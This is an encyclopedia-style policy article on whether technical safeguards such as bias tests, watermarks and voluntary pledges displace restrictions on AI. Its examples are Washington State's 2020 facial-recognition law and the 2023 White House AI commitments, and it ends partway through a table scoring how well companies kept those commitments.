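# Technical safeguards offered as alternatives to restrictions on AI

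## Safeguards, restrictions and how one can take the place of the other

When governments consider banning or limiting an artificial intelligence (AI) system, companies and some officials often propose a technical safeguard instead. An early example involved facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. In 2019, San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California and Somerville in Massachusetts passed bans on it. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied, most notably in Washington State, for milder laws that would allow the technology but require tests for bias, as Rodrigo Ochigame reported in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Later proposals have included hidden watermarks in generated images, filters that block certain requests to a chatbot, age checks, and tests of new models before release.

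A safeguard is a technical measure meant to reduce the harm a system does while leaving it available. A restriction is a rule that forbids, suspends or limits making, releasing or using a system. Displacement happens when lawmakers or regulators drop, weaken, postpone or lift a restriction because someone offered or adopted a safeguard. A safeguard is a mitigation if it measurably reduces the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. It is a delaying tactic, whatever its sponsors intended, if it holds off the restriction without much reducing that harm in the meantime.

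Replacing a restriction with a safeguard can be good or bad, depending largely on which harm the restriction was meant to prevent. A safeguard that works may replace a clumsy ban to everyone's benefit. A test for bias may lead a vendor to reduce false matches, but it doesn't help people who object to the police tracking them at all, and a more accurate system would track them better.

The definition of a delaying tactic leaves out motive because motives are hard to observe and are poor predictors of results. An engineer can build a filter in good faith and watch users defeat it within a week, while a company that cares only about escaping a ban may pay for a filter that works. In The Intercept, Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, described a private meeting in January 2019 between Joichi Ito, then the lab's director, and Mustafa Suleyman, founding co-chair of the Partnership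 on AI, which five large technology companies had set up. The two discussed how the promotion of "AI ethics" had become a "whitewashing" effort, and both maintained that they had started with nobler aims. Even if they were entirely sincere, it would still be an open question whether the Partnership's work had held off any law or reduced any harm.

### The economics of pre-emption

Economists had a theory of such offers long before the present debate over AI. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats a campaign for regulation as an "entry" into politics, like a new firm's entry into a market. Organising and lobbying take time and money, so citizens campaign only if they expect the new rule to be worth more than the effort. A company that restrains itself voluntarily makes a campaign less likely, because a rule would then add less. In the usual theory of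 markets, an established firm keeps rivals out by making sure they would do badly, whereas here it keeps campaigners out by treating them better than it otherwise would. The paper also found this pattern in data on toxic chemicals. Firms cut their releases where membership of conservation groups grew, and the paper treats that growth as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system does 100 units of harm. A ban would cut the harm to 20, and its advocates consider the burden of winning it equal to 35 units of harm. Without an alternative, the ban would remove 80 units, so they campaign for it. The company then proposes a safeguard that people believe will cut the harm to 50. The ban would now remove only 30 more units, which is less than the burden of campaigning, so the advocates stop.

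| What happens | Harm left | Spent on the campaign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Advocates win the ban | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Safeguard works as believed | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Safeguard barely works | 90 | 0 | 90 |

If the safeguard really leaves the harm at 90, the advocates were wrong to stop, because the ban was still worth 70 to them and would have cost 35 to win. The break-even point is 55, which is the 20 of harm that the ban would leave plus the 35 it would cost to win. The campaign ends if people believe the safeguard will bring the harm below 55, but the public is better off than it would have been with the campaign only if the harm really falls below that point. Verification matters so much because the advocates can give up wrongly only when the believed figure differs from the true one.

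Verification can also benefit the company. If the advocates think the safeguard probably works but see more than a one-in-eight chance that it leaves the harm at 90, the harm they expect rises above 55 and they go back to campaigning. A company whose safeguard works therefore has its own reason to let an outsider measure it, while a company with one that doesn't work has a reason to refuse.

Pre-emption benefits both the company and those who would have paid for the campaign when the true harm falls below the break-even point and the safeguard costs the company less than the ban would. But the people who suffer the remaining harm may not be the ones who would have paid for the campaign, and for them 50 is worse than 20.

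A weaker threat also leads to a weaker safeguard. The example assumed that a campaign is sure to succeed. If it has only an even chance, the advocates can expect half the benefit for the same 35, so a safeguard that leaves the harm just under 90 is enough to make them stop, even without deception.

Lyon gave a hopeful reading of the theory in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine Regulation. Politics uses up the resources of everyone who takes part and often produces inflexible rules, so avoiding it has a real benefit. If the industry's efforts fall short, activists can campaign again with the resources they saved. A mistake can therefore be corrected, but only if somebody notices that the harm is still at 90, and only if the second campaign takes no more resources than the first. It would take more if the industry had grown in the meantime or the public had lost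 interest.

Voluntary action can also make a restriction more likely. Lyon's example is DuPont, the leading maker of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve production by 1999. After new evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999, and in June 1990 governments tightened the treaty to a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont's offer had shown governments that substitutes were affordable. The company was also well ahead of its competitors in making the substitutes, so it gained most from the stricter rule.

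### Whether voluntary measures really weaken support for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the idea in experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In one set of scenarios, firms promised either 30% or 70% recycled content in plastic packaging, and either half or all of them took part. In simulations based on the results (Malhotra, 2019), the side that wanted government rules prevailed in 68% of cases without self-regulation, 16% when the whole industry made a shallow commitment, and 4% when it made a deep one. People seem to have paid more attention to how many firms signed up than to what the firms promised. Malhotra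 concluded that outside auditors may need to check such programmes and publish their findings.

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much less. They ran two experiments with over 2,800 participants, using real corporate pledges. Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Walmart's efforts on insecticides that harm bees raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who read about Walmart thought the problem was already on its way to being solved, which lowered support, but also that Walmart was less likely to resist a law, which raised it. When they repeated the earlier experiment on industry-wide action, they found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less than two points among participants who passed a check that they had taken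 in the information.

So a large effect on ordinary voters looks doubtful. The effect on officials and activists probably matters more for AI, where a few legislators often decide a bill's fate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence about firms that lobby regulators directly, or about activists who switch from seeking laws to seeking pledges.

The American chemical industry provides evidence on whether such programmes reduce harm. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to follow. It did so partly to forestall government intervention, and a past president of the association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate". Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation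 reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, correcting for firms' choice of whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution intensity by 15.1%, in a period when plants in the sample were cutting pollution by an average of 4% a year. The programme did not require outside certification in those years, and the researchers warned against relying on programmes designed that way.

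However, an audit may not be enough. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, and Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that on average it had no statistically discernible effect. A certificate is evidence that a firm follows a code, but the advocates in the example need to know whether the harm is at 50 or at 90, and somebody has to measure the harm to find that out.

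### Technology as a way of shaping the law

Legal scholars have described a wider set of moves than the economists did. Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, distinguished two ways a group can reduce the burden a law places on it. Mechanisms of change, mainly lobbying, reduce the penalty for some conduct and tend to require the group to act together. Mechanisms of avoidance reduce the chance of detection. They need little organisation but depend on a weakness in the particular law. Wu's main case was music file sharing. Copyright holders had long enforced their rights against the few businesses able to distribute music on a mass scale, and programmers wrote software that distributed music without them.

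Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, apply this scheme to AI with one amendment. Wu treated computer code as a means of avoidance, but they argue that technical tools can also serve as mechanisms of change. Their examples of avoidance include federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices so that the raw data never reach the company. Google told the European Commission in 2021 that such privacy techniques deserved priority and would make it hard to give regulators the direct access to datasets that the draft AI Act required. Yew and Judge discuss evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, as a mechanism of change. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, yet as too "nascent" a science for detailed legislation. Research to mature the science then adds to the standing of the voluntary promises.

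Both descriptions can be true, because a test may be good enough to trigger extra precautions inside a company but still too crude for a court to base a penalty on. But it is suspicious that the conclusion favours voluntary measures each time. Yew and Judge accept in some cases that a tool which diverts regulators may also protect people well. In the terms defined above, their argument is about displacement and leaves open whether a given safeguard is a mitigation.

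Ochigame's account in The Intercept covers the years just before, when "ethical AI" was the usual phrase. It describes three possibilities for regulation: voluntary ethical principles with no legal regulation; moderate regulation that encourages or requires technical adjustments that don't conflict much with profits; and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans deployment. Technology companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. Some big firms may prefer mild regulation to none, because they can afford compliance teams more easily than small rivals can. Ochigame saw this firsthand in a dispute over a California bill that expanded the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed the scores outright. The Partnership on AI drafted a statement on minimum requirements for using them responsibly, and conceded in the final version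 that many experts think nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame was a participant with firm views and had also volunteered for a group that campaigns to abolish prisons. The article is good evidence of what insiders wrote and said to one another, but much weaker evidence that any legislator acted differently as a result.

A demand for more evidence can delay a law even when nobody offers a safeguard. Yew and Judge cite Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the "deny and delay" playbook of the debates over tobacco and climate change. In the worked example, legislators might decide to wait because they thought the harm could be 100 or could be 40, even if nobody believed it had fallen to 50. Waiting would sometimes be right, and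 critics of safeguards also ask for evidence when they want proof that a filter works. A request for evidence is fair, rather than a stalling tactic, if the waiting period produces that evidence, which often depends on the companies that hold the data.

### The case for starting with voluntary practice

Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, made the opposing case during the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, when several companies were publishing safety frameworks. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* argues that legislators who regulate a new technology in advance have to guess at both the harms and the remedies, and may guess badly. When companies try a practice voluntarily, legislators learn whether it is workable before they make it compulsory. In aviation, airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and these later formed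 the basis of federal rules. Voluntary practice can have legal force even before a statute exists. Courts that decide whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a precaution that most of the industry takes can become the standard for judging the rest.

On this view, a safeguard adopted before a law is a first draft of that law. Wildeford acknowledges that this approach can fail. Companies can withdraw a promise whenever they like, as Google did in early 2025 when it dropped a 2018 commitment not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. A careful firm may lose ground to a careless one, so each has a reason to cut corners even if all would prefer that nobody did. Aviation had decades to learn from its accidents, but AI is moving faster, and some of its failures could be too large to learn from. Wildeford therefore treats voluntary commitments as a beginning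 that should probably lead to binding rules.

Dean Ball, a fellow at the policy organisation Fathom and at the Mercatus Center, doubts that a government regulator would do the job well. Ball's first concern in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is capture, in which regulated firms come to shape the rules that govern them. This can happen without corruption, because firms in a technical field know more than the officials, who find it hard not to defer to them. Ball worries at least as much about capture by lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose business to AI. A single regulator with broad powers would give each of these groups one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review whatever the system produces. Agencies also adopt new technology late, and Congress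 may underfund them even when both parties support their work, as Ball says it has done with the office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Ball would instead have the government license competing private bodies to certify developers who opt in, and shield those developers from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the doubt to nearly all laws written for one technology, because they go out of date, agencies are slow to revise them, and large incumbents help to write them. Dickinson would rely on general law, which prohibits fraud whatever tool is used to commit it.

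These arguments are strong against a broad new agency but weaker against a legislature voting on a single use. Ball holds that legislatures should settle conflicts between economic interests and the public, and a vote on whether the police may use facial recognition is such a decision. The worry about incumbents applies to compulsory safeguards as well as to bans. Dickinson and Ochigame start from opposing positions but agree that large firms can comfortably accept technical rules they helped to shape.

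### Four questions, and the missing comparison

Neither camp can settle a particular case by theory. The outcome turns on facts that differ from one bill or product to the next, and four questions bring them out:

1. Which restriction was live? A bill close to passage is a stronger threat than a petition, and in the economic model a stronger threat draws a better offer.
2. Who offered what? A company may write the safeguard into a bill, promise it in public or merely praise the idea, and sometimes the offer comes from an official.
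3. What became of the restriction? Lawmakers may drop it, narrow it, postpone it or pass it anyway.
4. How did the safeguard perform once it was in place, judged by the harm that the restriction was about?

The third question is difficult because displacement is a causal claim, that the restriction failed *because of* the safeguard. To be certain, one would have to know what the same legislature would have done that year without the offer. Most bills fail for ordinary reasons such as cost, lack of time or a governor's opposition, and if a bill would have failed anyway, the safeguard did not displace it.

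Timing is the first thing to check when judging whether a safeguard displaced a restriction, but it can mislead. President Clinton's administration proposed energy taxes early in 1993, dropped them by June because of political resistance, and announced voluntary programmes on climate change later that year. The tax had failed before the programmes appeared, though someone who knew only that they replaced it might think they had displaced it. Yet Lyon, in Regulation, points out that an industry has more reason to fight a strict rule if it expects a gentle, subsidised programme to follow the rule's defeat. The expectation of a safeguard can therefore help defeat a restriction before any safeguard is formally offered.

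Stated reasons are more direct. If a governor cites the safeguard in a veto message, or a minister cites it in a speech, that is good evidence that it influenced the decision, although politicians also cite convenient reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. Lobbying letters and consultation replies show what a company asked for and when, but not that the request succeeded. A close match between the request and the result makes influence more likely. For instance, Yew and Judge recount that Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and that the final law exempts free and open-source systems apart from certain categories, including high-risk ones. Other people had asked for the same thing, so even a close match does not prove that Google influenced the law.

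The closest thing to a control group is a jurisdiction that faced the same choice and adopted the restriction, as the four cities did on facial recognition. The comparison is rough because such places differ in their politics and often in how much they had at stake. It still shows that the restriction was politically possible somewhere, and over time it can show how well the restriction worked.

Answering the fourth question also requires that information, because a safeguard should be judged against the harm that would have remained under the restriction, which is seldom zero. The ban in the worked example left 20 units of harm, and real bans leave some too because of foreign websites, exemptions and weak enforcement. Total harm also changes as a technology spreads. If a filter blocks half of all abusive requests in a year when their number triples, people will suffer more harm than before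 the filter existed, though less than they would have without it.

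## Facial recognition in Washington State: accuracy tests instead of a moratorium

In 2019 and 2020, the Washington State legislature considered whether to suspend government use of facial recognition or allow it under conditions, including accuracy tests. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union campaigned for a moratorium. Microsoft, headquartered near Seattle, supported the conditions, and the legislature adopted them in March 2020.

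Critics objected that facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, and that even when it makes no mistakes, it lets the police identify and follow people in public.

### The moratorium bill of 2019

HB 1654, introduced by Representative Cindy Ryu and several colleagues in January 2019, would have barred state and local agencies from using facial recognition until the state had met certain conditions. One condition, according to the Washington State House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis HB 1654* (2019), was a report by the attorney general on whether independent tests showed significant differences in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. Advocates of a moratorium therefore also wanted accuracy tests, with the results available before agencies used the technology.

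That February, the House technology committee replaced the moratorium with a duty to follow the state's existing rules on biometric data, which generally require notice and consent. It kept a ban on monitoring public spaces without probable cause, the level of suspicion that police need for an arrest. Later that month, the House budget committee deleted almost everything except a rule that police could not treat a match as their only ground for probable cause, according to the Washington State House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019). The bill died in the House Rules Committee.

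Several ordinary obstacles may explain why the moratorium bill stalled. Police organisations opposed it, and the Department of Licensing warned that the bill would prevent it from issuing enhanced driver's licences, for which federal rules require facial recognition. Legislators also had a milder alternative, a data-privacy bill with its own rules on facial recognition, but that stalled in the House too. Biometric Update's *Proposed Washington State facial recognition and data privacy law stalls in House* quotes Zack Hudgins, who chaired the technology committee, on the need to include the most affected communities in the discussions.

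Microsoft's witness, Natasha Crampton, spoke neither for nor against HB 1654. Legislative staff did not match remarks to speakers, but the only other neutral witness represented the Department of Licensing, so it was probably Crampton who argued that facial recognition can reunite missing children with their families and speed up passport checks, and that the bill would block many such uses along with the harmful ones. In a December 2018 essay, *Facial recognition: It's time for action*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also argued that without a legal minimum, companies would face a race to the bottom in which the least scrupulous won the business. He proposed that vendors open their systems to outside tests, that trained people review important decisions, and that police get a court order before tracking a particular person in public.

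### How SB 6280 became law

In January 2020, Representative Debra Entenman introduced a new moratorium, HB 2856, which went further than Ryu's bill by also covering businesses open to the public. The technology committee approved it on 4 February, with nine members signing and none dissenting. The ACLU of Washington testified for it. Axon and Motorola, which sell equipment to police, testified against it, as did the state's sheriffs and police chiefs, who said officers treat a match only as a lead, like an anonymous tip. The bill went to the Rules Committee on 6 February. A week later, the Consumer Federation of America's *PASS HB 2856 Face Surveillance Moratorium* (2020), a coalition letter, urged House leaders to pass it, but LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2020) records no further progress.

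Senator Joe Nguyen's SB 6280 was moving through the Senate at the same time. Input's *A Microsoft employee penned Washington's sketchy facial recognition law* pointed out that Nguyen worked for Microsoft. His job does not prove that the company wrote the bill, since Washington's legislators serve part-time and many have other jobs. The bill's contents are better evidence of Microsoft's influence, because Smith's essay had already included outside tests, human review and court orders for tracking. Microsoft's Irene Plenefisch was also the only witness besides Nguyen to support the bill at its main House hearing.

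The Senate passed SB 6280 by 30 votes to 18 on 19 February. The House passed it by 63 to 33 on 6 March, but only after adding much stronger enforcement. The table compares the moratorium with the House's version and the final law, drawing on the Washington State House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020) and *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), and on the text of the act.

| | Moratorium (HB 2856) | SB 6280 as the House passed it | SB 6280 as enacted |
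|---|---|---|---|
| Government use | Banned until July 2023, with a few exceptions | Allowed under conditions | Allowed under conditions |
| Systems already in use | Banned | Suspended until they complied | Exempt from the reporting rules until the contract's renewal |
| Approval by a council or similar body | Not applicable | Required | Not required |
| Use by businesses | Banned in places open to the public | Allowed with notice, consent and testing | Not covered |
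| Lawsuits by people harmed | Yes | Yes | No provision |

The Senate refused the House's changes. Negotiators from both chambers wrote a compromise, which the Senate rejected, and then a second one. The second passed on 12 March by 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate, according to the Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6280 Synopsis as Enacted* (2020). Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on 31 March but vetoed the section that created a task force on the technology, because the budget did not fund it. Eight of the task force's 21 seats would have gone to groups representing communities that have historically been surveilled.

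It is hard to tell whether SB 6280 displaced the moratorium. The nine committee members who had approved the moratorium voted 7 to 2 for the House's version of SB 6280 three weeks later, so most of those who had been ready to go further did move to the safeguards bill. Entenman herself called the final text "a sensible compromise" in the Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. However, the Senate would not accept a right to sue, so it was unlikely to accept a ban, and the budget committee had gutted Ryu's bill a year before SB 6280 existed. The House's enforcement package was the clearer loss, because it had actually passed one chamber by a wide margin.

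### What the law requires

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020) took effect in July 2021. An agency that wants to use facial recognition must first file a notice of intent with its council or governing board (state agencies file with a technology board). It must then write an accountability report that describes the system, its purpose, its rate of false matches, its likely effects on civil liberties and the rules for handling data. Before finishing the report, the agency must take public comments and hold at least three community meetings. It must publish the final report at least 90 days before it starts using the system. The council must post the report but has no power under the act to reject it.

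The agency's contract must require the vendor to provide a technical interface through which outsiders can submit images and check the accuracy of the results for different groups. If independent tests find "material unfair performance differences", the vendor has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. The testers must give the vendor their methods and data so that it can reproduce the results.

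The act requires an agency to test the system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but no one is required to run the independent tests for differences between groups. The act does not define a material difference, name anyone to approve the vendor's plan, or require the agency to stop using the system in the meantime. An accountability report must explain how the agency will deal with error rates above 1%, but a system with a higher rate remains legal. Critics raised several of these gaps at the House hearing. Industry opponents objected instead that small developers who don't offer their software publicly would find the interface a burden and should be able to rely on federal tests.

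Other rules govern how agencies use the technology. A trained person with authority to change the outcome must review any decision that affects someone's housing, employment, criminal case or other important interests. Police may not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, and prosecutors' offices and other agencies must tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition. Agencies may not select people for facial recognition because of their religion, politics or race.

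Police also need a warrant to track someone over time or identify people in real time, except in emergencies or when a court authorises a search for a missing person. They do not need one to compare a single crime-scene photograph with a mugshot database. Both sides overstated this part of the law. The act does not generally limit use to gathering evidence of serious crimes under a warrant, although Washington State Senate Democrats announced that it did. Police do need a warrant to identify people in a crowd in real time, contrary to the ACLU of Washington's claim that agencies could scan whole crowds "without any restrictions". But they could record the crowd and search the faces later without one, as long as they did not try to follow anyone's movements.

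The ACLU was right about enforcement. The act sets no penalties, names no agency to enforce it and gives nobody a right to sue. A defendant might still challenge a search in an ordinary criminal case, but someone whom the police scanned and never charged would probably not know about the search.

### Which objection an accuracy test can answer

In a hypothetical case, police cameras scan 10,000 people at a festival, half from group A and half from group B. The system wrongly flags one person from group A and nine from group B. An outside test reveals the gap, the vendor retrains the software, and at the next festival it wrongly flags one person from each group. Eight fewer innocent people have to explain themselves to the police, and the unfair disparity is gone. But the police have still scanned 10,000 faces and can identify everyone in their database who attended.

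Testing facial recognition systems and fixing them answers the objection to errors, but it doesn't help a person who stays away from a protest because the police might record who was there. Supporters of HB 1654 told legislators in 2019 that even an unbiased system changes people's willingness to go about their lives in public. Improving accuracy can make this harm worse, which was Ochigame's complaint about "fair" facial recognition. Training slides from the state's technology agency, *Facial Recognition* (2023), also separate the risks of a system that fails from the risks of one that works.

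Requiring a warrant addresses part of the objection to surveillance, because a judge can refuse to issue one. The requirement legally restricts a particular use of the software, and it would have the same effect if nobody ever tested the software. Treating SB 6280 as a single safeguard is therefore misleading, because it combines a weak accuracy test with a real but narrow restriction on tracking.

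### Error rates and wrongful arrests

Facial recognition has become much more accurate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, tests algorithms that companies submit. In *Revised Staff Report*, Bowman (2021) told the council of King County, which includes Seattle, that these algorithms failed to find a matching face among 12 million portraits 4% of the time in 2014 and 0.2% of the time in 2018. The best algorithms have improved further since. But these results come from good photographs, and accuracy falls with blurred or angled images from security cameras.

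Facial recognition can miss the right person or match the wrong one, and wrongful arrests come from the second error. In December 2019 a NIST study by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka found that false matches in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than for others. The most accurate algorithms tended to have smaller gaps, and a few used for database searches had almost none. A witness against SB 6280 told the House that error rates were 100 times higher for people of color than for white people, but that figure was the top of NIST's range and did not describe every system. People in the debate also often cited a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested software that guesses a person's gender, a different task from identification. It found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8%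 for lighter-skinned men.

Some facial recognition systems in use are still less accurate for some groups than for others. Tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, made public in December 2025, showed that the software police used to search a national photo database wrongly matched Black and Asian people more often than white people at some settings.

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to footage of a shoplifter. Five years later The Washington Post had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States, and the true number is probably higher because police often don't disclose that they used the technology. Better software would prevent some of these cases, but Williams's case also shows a weakness in Washington's rule that a match cannot be the only evidence. Detroit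 detectives also had an identification from a security contractor, who picked Williams's photo from a line-up but had seen only the same footage. Such an identification adds little to the evidence, because the software already selects people who look like the suspect.

### What Washington's agencies did

Two years after the law took effect, InvestigateWest's *Federal aid is supercharging local WA police surveillance tech* found that the state courts' administrative office had received no reports of warrants for tracking people with facial recognition. Judges have to report such a warrant only after it expires or when they refuse it, so the office would not have known of any still active. Officials in King and Spokane counties could not search their records for this type of warrant. A clerk in Pierce County looked through a batch and found none, and a senior King County prosecutor was confident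 that none existed.

These answers could mean that police obey the law and seldom track anyone, or that they track people without warrants. The Spokane County sheriff's office bought video software whose maker advertises facial recognition, but deputies said they had asked for that feature to be disabled. Four suburban police departments near Seattle had experimented with facial recognition since at least 2016, and the reporters could not determine whether they still used it. Any system already under contract when the law took effect needed no accountability report until the contract came up for renewal.

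At least one agency started the procedure. In August 2023 William Kehoe, the state's chief information officer, filed *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents*, which covered optional face or voice checks for residents who log in to government services. Kehoe (2023) promised an accountability report if the agency decided to go ahead with facial recognition, and mentioned early talks with the state's equity office and its department for blind people. A voluntary login check is about the mildest use the law covers. Local police file with their own city or county councils, so finding out how many have complied would mean searching each council's records.

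There is little measured evidence that the act has worked. No public count compares searches, false matches or wrongful stops in Washington before and after the act, and the act does not require agencies to publish one. The House's version would have required annual reports on the extent and effectiveness of each agency's use, but the final law left out that requirement.

### Places that chose differently

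The state law did not prevent local bans. In June 2021, the King County Council voted unanimously to prohibit its departments, including the sheriff's office, from using facial recognition, and gave people harmed by a violation the right to sue. That November, 57% of voters in Bellingham approved a ban for their city. Each ban covered only the agencies of one local government, so King County's does not bind the city police departments inside the county.

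Police have also found ways round bans. MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post that officers in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run photographs through facial recognition for them. King County's ordinance guards against this by allowing the county to use evidence from another agency's search only if the county did not request the search.

Other places loosened their rules. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission. A year later it gave general permission, on condition that the software had scored at least 98% for true matches in a NIST test, with little variation between groups. Virginia is a clearer case than Washington of a safeguard displacing a restriction, because it already had the restriction and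 lifted it in exchange for an accuracy standard. The standard also includes a number that anyone can check. But a true-match score measures how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database, and is weak evidence of how often it picks an innocent person when the right one isn't there.

Within three months of SB 6280's passage, three vendors went further than the law required. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, later extending the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not do so until a national law governed it. Microsoft's position weakens the idea that it backed SB 6280 just to protect sales to police at home. The three companies' decisions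 also show that a pause was commercially bearable, at least for companies with many other products. Specialist vendors continued to sell to police, as one would expect from Smith's argument about a race to the bottom.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has barred police from using real-time facial recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, police need a national law that permits it and authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Washington's warrant rule also restricts real-time identification but has no list of serious crimes, so a judge could in principle approve it for a minor one. Both laws are much more permissive about searches of recorded images.

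Britain has expanded live facial recognition. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the system used by police in London and South Wales and found no statistically significant difference in its accuracy between ethnic groups when operators set the threshold for a match high enough. The police cited the result to defend the technology, and in August 2025 the government announced ten more camera vans for seven forces. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras had scanned more than three million faces and contributed to 962 arrests, with ten false alerts. Eight of those ten involved Black people, so there was still a disparity to explain despite the very low error rate. But nearly all the faces scanned belonged to people the police had no reason to look for, and the system had processed those faces correctly.

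## The White House pledges of 2023 and voluntary model testing in the United States

Washington State's legislature wrote its safeguards into a statute, but the federal government started with voluntary pledges from companies. In July 2023, seven AI companies told President Biden's White House that they would test their most powerful new models before release, protect them from theft and find ways to mark AI-generated pictures and sound.

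The restrictions under discussion at the time were sweeping but far from becoming law. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can we best navigate the frontier of AI regulation?* (2023). In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license models above a certain capability level. According to the theory of pre-emption, companies facing such a weak threat will offer commitments that demand little of them.

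### Eight promises

The companies promised to red-team new models, which means having people try to make them misbehave, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it, and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They pledged to develop watermarks or provenance records for audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

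*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the companies that signed the pledges. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so a company that never surpassed GPT-4 would have promised nothing about its own models. The September version fixed this by covering new models more powerful than the company's own best existing one.

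GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the White House announcement gave no details on how companies would decide whether to deploy a model or let anyone download it. This was the most important omission, because a company could red-team a model, find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking its pledge.

Officials presented the pledges as an interim measure until laws were in place. Under the text, the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the White House said it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, praised the pledges for a different reason, calling them "soft law" that officials and companies could write and revise much faster than a statute, which is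 an argument for pledges even where a statute is possible.

The October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government, so part of the first promise became a legal duty within about three months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended that duty but left the voluntary commitments in place. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the testing or release of powerful models. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers people who publish sexual images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and the platforms that host them. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology-policy researcher at Berkeley, said in *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate*, an article on the pledges' first anniversary, that without comprehensive legislation, the best the country could do was demand that companies follow through.

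### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues examined whether the companies had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase taken from the text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 363, and settled the others in discussion with the rest of the team. Much of the disagreement came from the vagueness of the promises, since readers can differ over whether a company has done enough to "protect children".

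The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average scores for each commitment varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or visual models and scored full marks anyway |
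| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with the government |
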